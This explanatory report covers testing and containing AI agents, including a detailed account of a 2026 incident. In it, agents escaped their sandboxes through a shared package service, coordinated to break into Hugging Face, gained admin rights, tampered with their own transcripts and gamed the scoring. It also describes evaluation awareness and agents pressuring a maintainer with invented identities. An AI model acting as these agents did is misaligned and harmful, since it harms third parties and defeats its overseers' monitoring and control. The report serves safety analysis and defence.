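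The point at which a test begins can change its result. Radar Digital reports that when Anthropic replayed AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of attempts. Adding notes about the risk to real people reduced this to 13%. Once the attack was under way, however, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and telling it that its targets were real raised this only to 5%. A test that covered only the decision to start would have made the notes look like a good safeguard.

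### Asking the agent what it would do

Asking a model questions takes fewer resources and is safer than running realistic tests, but its answers can be poor predictors of its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two methods in their replays. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the software maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the attack or let it continue with simulated tools.

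After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after 16 edits it attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did varied with the wording of the question, and for some models the gap was unclear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

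A developer who wants to know how an agent behaves therefore has to watch it work. The agent's answers are still useful for checking whether it understands the rules.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual. If it concludes that its targets are simulated, it may attack more readily, and the test will overstate the danger. It may instead hold back because it thinks someone is checking whether it behaves properly, in which case the test will understate the danger.

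A 2025 experiment measured the second effect by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI models. *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights, September '25* reports that removing the models' remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Those models are now old, so the effect may differ in size in current ones, but the experiment shows that awareness of being tested can change behaviour.

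Newer models seem to suspect tests more often. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during the company's own behavioural tests, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by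 how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could remove much of the evidence from its clean runs. Suppose an agent completes 300 clean runs and considers whether it is in a test in 96% of them. It showed no suspicion in only 12 runs. If the developer relies on those alone, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 22%. This is the pessimistic case, because an agent may suspect a test and still behave normally.

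It may not be pessimistic enough, though, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned in 2% of its runs that the challenge might be an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. When AISI asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, it said an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the suspicion, so the share of runs in which Mythos 5 suspected an alignment evaluation at the time could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

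The newer Anthropic models in AISI's study attacked less and suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. Apollo Research had a similar problem with early versions of Opus 4.6, which recognised tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

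The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real deployment more closely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, and it also checked whether the models could tell the test from real use.

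A developer can run a check like this by showing the model a mix of test and real transcripts and asking which are which. If it does no better than guessing, the test is at least hard to recognise. If it does much better, its explanations may reveal what to fix, such as simulated customers who never make spelling mistakes. Some clues will remain as long as the agent is restricted. For example, a refund agent that never sees a payment over $50 could reasonably suspect that it is being tested.

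### A paired test of one limit

A developer can measure how much a limit affects an agent's score by running the same tasks with and without the limit. For example, an agent might solve 62 of 100 coding tasks with a one-hour limit and 70 without it.

| | Solved without the limit | Not solved without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the limit | 58 | 4 |
| Not solved with the limit | 12 | 26 |

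In 84 tasks the result was the same both times, so the comparison depends on the other 16. If the limit made no difference, each of those 16 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would be

2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.08

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 16 coin tosses can give zero, one, two, three and four heads. Statisticians call the result of the calculation an exact two-sided p-value. It is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not settle whether the limit lowered the score. A common approximation gives a p-value just under 0.05, so it matters little which side of the threshold the result falls on.

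The developer also can't conclude that the limit is harmless. With results changing on 16 tasks, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 14 tasks in a hundred to a gain of about one. If the developer ran 200 tasks and the proportions stayed the same, with 24 solved only without the limit and 8 only with it, the p-value would fall to 0.007.

Using the same tasks in both conditions makes the comparison more sensitive. If the agent had solved 62 of one set of 100 tasks and 70 of a different set, the p-value would be about 0.23, because one set might have been easier. The model version, the prompt and everything else in the sandbox should also stay the same, and the order of the two conditions should be random.

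Luck probably explains the four tasks that the agent solved only with the limit, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Luck may also explain some of the 12. To see how often results change by chance, the developer can run the tasks twice under identical conditions and count how many results differ.

We may learn more about whether the time limit lowered the score from reading the records of the 12 tasks than from the p-value. If the one-hour limit stopped the agent in the middle of a promising repair on nine of them, it lowered the score on those tasks. If the agent gave up after ten minutes on all 12, the limit can't have lowered the score unless the agent knew about it and changed its approach.

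The condition without the limit also has to be safe. Doubling a time limit inside a sealed microVM adds little risk, but removing the network restrictions from a cyber test would recreate the conditions of July 2026. To study the effect of network access, the developer could instead compare two sandboxes that have no internet access, one with only the listed libraries and one with a local copy of the whole public collection, which gives the agent much more to work with.

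## Conditions under which the limits no longer bound the harm

The refund company can call $4,000 its agent's worst case only while certain things stay true. More generally, limits put a ceiling on the harm only if:

- every effect the agent has on the world passes through one of the limits
- each action that the limits permit has a maximum cost
- the agent can't change the limits
- one cap covers all the agents together
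- the people in charge keep the limits in place even when loosening them would be convenient

If any of these fails, the harm may be far worse than the calculated worst case. In July 2026 several failed together at OpenAI, whose agents got out of their sandboxes and attacked another company.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could all install software from one shared internal service. They used that service as a message board, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

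The technical report that OpenAI published on the incident traces the problem back to training runs in the spring.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet during training and wrote to Hugging Face using other people's exposed credentials | An internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access at around this time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the software service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
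| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service with tighter access and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | It did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test and discover the link to Hugging Face |

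The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI took three more days to discover that its agents were involved.

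OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at the company for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined anyway, mainly because they expected it to help the group.

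The agents' goal was to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours the group had worked out how to generate the flags without solving anything. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first day.

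The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's systems after July 13 or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They had to rely on AI models for much of the reading, and they say these models are often unreliable, so figures such as 700 are estimates. They also admit that some of their wording was influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Even so, the main finding is hard to doubt, because the agents' own messages survive and OpenAI also says that agents coordinated the attack.

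### Effects that go around a limit

On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through the software service, which it was allowed to use. Anything an agent may contact is part of the boundary, and an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can.

After the incident, OpenAI removed the service from these sandboxes and initially blocked all outgoing connections. It now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers.

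A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each layer fails in 1 run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 1 run out of 10,000. If a tenth of one layer's failures also defeat the other, for example because both make an exception for the same service, both fail in about 1 run out of 1,000. The developer should therefore ask, for every service on the allowlist, what an agent could reach if it controlled that service completely.

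The security firm Trail of Bits tested whether OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of a virtual machine. It concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because it has too many features that the agent can attack (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Switching off features that a test doesn't need, such as a display, makes escape harder.

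### Permitted actions with no maximum cost

Limiting which parts of a system an agent can reach does little to limit what it can do with them. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym-booking agent that was restricted to certain functions of the booking system but not to one customer's reservations. The agent called only approved functions, but a call could still affect another customer's booking.

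CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a particular resource and a condition. The gym's system would then let the agent cancel only bookings that belong to the customer who is asking. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should get no more authority than the first. With these rules, the most harm a single cancellation can do is remove one customer's booking.

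It is much harder to set an upper limit on the harm an agent could do with internet access. OpenAI's agents found working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI could not have included those in its list of affordances, since it did not issue them and did not know they existed. An agent that can send arbitrary requests to the internet can use any password that a stranger has exposed there, so the developer should assume the worst case has no upper limit. The best fix is to allow only specific requests to specific addresses, or to give the agent saved copies of the pages it needs.

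### Agents that can change their own limits

On July 19, agents at OpenAI gained administrator rights over a group of research computers. They then created connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. An administrator can normally rewrite the rules that restrict other users, so none of the limits stored on those computers were reliable anymore.

OpenAI says it has since added controls that keep both agents and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries. To check a design for this weakness, a developer can assume that the agent fully controls everything inside a given boundary and list which limits would still hold. A spending cap that the payment company enforces would still hold, but the agent could change a cap stored in a settings file on its own machine.

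The agents also tried to change the record of what they had done. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the preparations remained visible. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. A developer should keep a second record somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on the network equipment, and compare the two.

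### Agents that work together

The loss formula multiplies one agent's loss by the number of agents, which assumes that they don't help each other, but the agents at OpenAI did. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, and later found a way to extract data. Hundreds of others built on that, and a different agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

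Stopping individual agents would have achieved less than usual, because some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test so that the others could learn from the results. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer for these experiments. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended.

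Separate limits for each agent would also have had to be very tight. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* puts the attack at roughly 17,600 actions over five days. That is an average of about 25 for each of the 700 agents, so a cap of 50 outside actions per agent would have allowed an attack about twice as large.

A developer can cap the total by counting actions where they leave the system and keeping one count for the whole group of agents. Each agent should also have its own credentials and nowhere to leave messages for other agents. OpenAI's agents all used the same credential for the software service until early July. The company is now building tools to stop every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

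The total has to include earlier runs. On July 19, agents powered by a different internal model found signing keys and code that previous agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Erasing shared storage between batches would have removed that material, but it would also have slowed software installation. Companies keep such storage to make installation faster.

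### Pressure to loosen the limits

OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls the early July repair a "band-aid" because it left a publicly known flaw in place. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. No published evidence shows that anyone at the company overruled a safety objection to meet a deadline.

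Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if a serious alert comes in and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, the test continued because nobody on call thought it necessary to stop. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Limits can also loosen gradually without anyone ignoring an alarm. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. That may be a reasonable trade, since staff can usually restart an internal service, but each extension of access risks making the next one look small.

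A rough calculation shows why it is hard to argue for keeping a limit. Suppose a restriction costs a team $2,000 a week in lost time, and without it the agent could do $5 million of damage. The restriction is worth having if the weekly chance of that damage is above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need 7,500 clean weeks to show that the chance is lower, which it will never have, while it will notice the lost $2,000 every week.

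The fix that causes the least friction is to make the limit easier to work under. A team that can get a realistic copy of the database in a minute has little reason to ask for the live one. Even then, the limit usually hinders work somewhat. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI expects its tighter test security to slow its own research while it fixes the flaws.

The calculation also goes wrong when the people who gain from loose limits don't bear the loss. OpenAI wanted the test results, but Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

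### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. The suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

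OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The events of May 26 support this, because by then agents had already reached the internet and used exposed credentials on Hugging Face, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the incident responders did not yet understand what the message board meant, but that would also suggest that the warnings were not reaching the right people. No court has yet tested any of these claims.

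If the suit succeeds, developers would have to include penalties as well as damage in their worst-case estimates. Congress may also add requirements. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two House members introduced on July 23, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

### Harm through people and permitted information

An agent that is allowed to talk to people can affect anything those people control. In AISI's July tests, agents invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks, and edited it under accounts that resembled its administrator's. Sending a message and editing a wiki page are ordinary actions, so a filter that checks only the type of action would allow them.

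Harm can also spread from one agent to another through the information they share. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that OpenAI's agents left instructions in shared storage that changed what other agents did. If personal assistants exchanged such instructions by email or through shared documents, he argues, they would have the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one system to the next. OpenAI could close the channel between its agents because its sandboxes did not need one, but a personal assistant that can't read email is of little use.

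A developer can reduce the amount of information that gets out. In the test of 40 billing-software bugs, the company could delete the agent's code and keep only a pass or fail for each bug. Each result is one bit, so the total is 40 bits. A typical encryption key has 128 bits, so the agent could not smuggle one out in a single test, even if someone outside knew how to decode the results.

A small amount of information can still do great harm if someone acts on it. Forty passes might persuade the company to give the agent access to its live billing system. Limits on the agent's actions can't fully prevent this, because the company itself makes the harmful decision. The company can require stronger evidence before important decisions, such as a second test by people who haven't seen the first result. Staff can also confirm unusual requests through a channel the agent can't use. Tests that involve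 persuasion should use only volunteers who know about the test.

### What agents do when a boundary is weak

When isolation fails, the harm depends on what the agent does next. Relying on good conduct is much safer for a single run than for a large group. Suppose each run has an independent 3% chance that the agent goes through a gap in its sandbox. Among 100 agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one will do so, and among 1,200, about 36 would. If the agents can share what they find, one may be enough to show the others the way through.

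A weak sandbox in training can let an agent out, and it may also teach later versions to look for a way out. OpenAI found cases in training where a model probed systems it was not supposed to touch, completed its task that way and received a reward. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. That model had also trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open.

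The agents' behavior also depended heavily on their instructions and surrounding software. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running models with the software and system prompt of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of over 100. Run length and task difficulty mattered too. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, and 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% that no model had ever solved.

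### Whether isolation can be enough

Many security specialists regard the 2026 incidents as ordinary negligence. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. The record largely supports this view. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations through connections that should have been closed, and AISI had left its connection open on purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

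Much of the AI safety community, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, takes the opposing view that the real problem is the agents' willingness to attack. More capable agents may learn to hide their reasoning and to find flaws that no defender knows about. OpenAI's agents had already found several previously unknown flaws. The repairs after July did not end the escapes. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent contacted an outside chatbot.

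Kapoor and Narayanan think the control of AI agents is still an unsolved problem and will keep up with the agents' abilities only if companies invest enough. But they expect an extra dollar to do more good if companies spend it on control than on making models behave as intended. That is almost certainly right for a company that has not yet closed its network or started watching its logs. It is less clear for a company that has done both, because the remaining escapes would depend on flaws nobody has found, and the agent's conduct would then matter more.

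Some researchers propose much stronger isolation. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), its director James Mickens has designed Guillotine with Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. The system would run a powerful model on specially built hardware with no connection to other networks, and with fail-safes like those around a nuclear reactor. This could suit a short test of a dangerous ability, but it would be of little use for an agent that issues refunds or answers email. Someone would also still have to read what the model wrote and decide whether to believe it.
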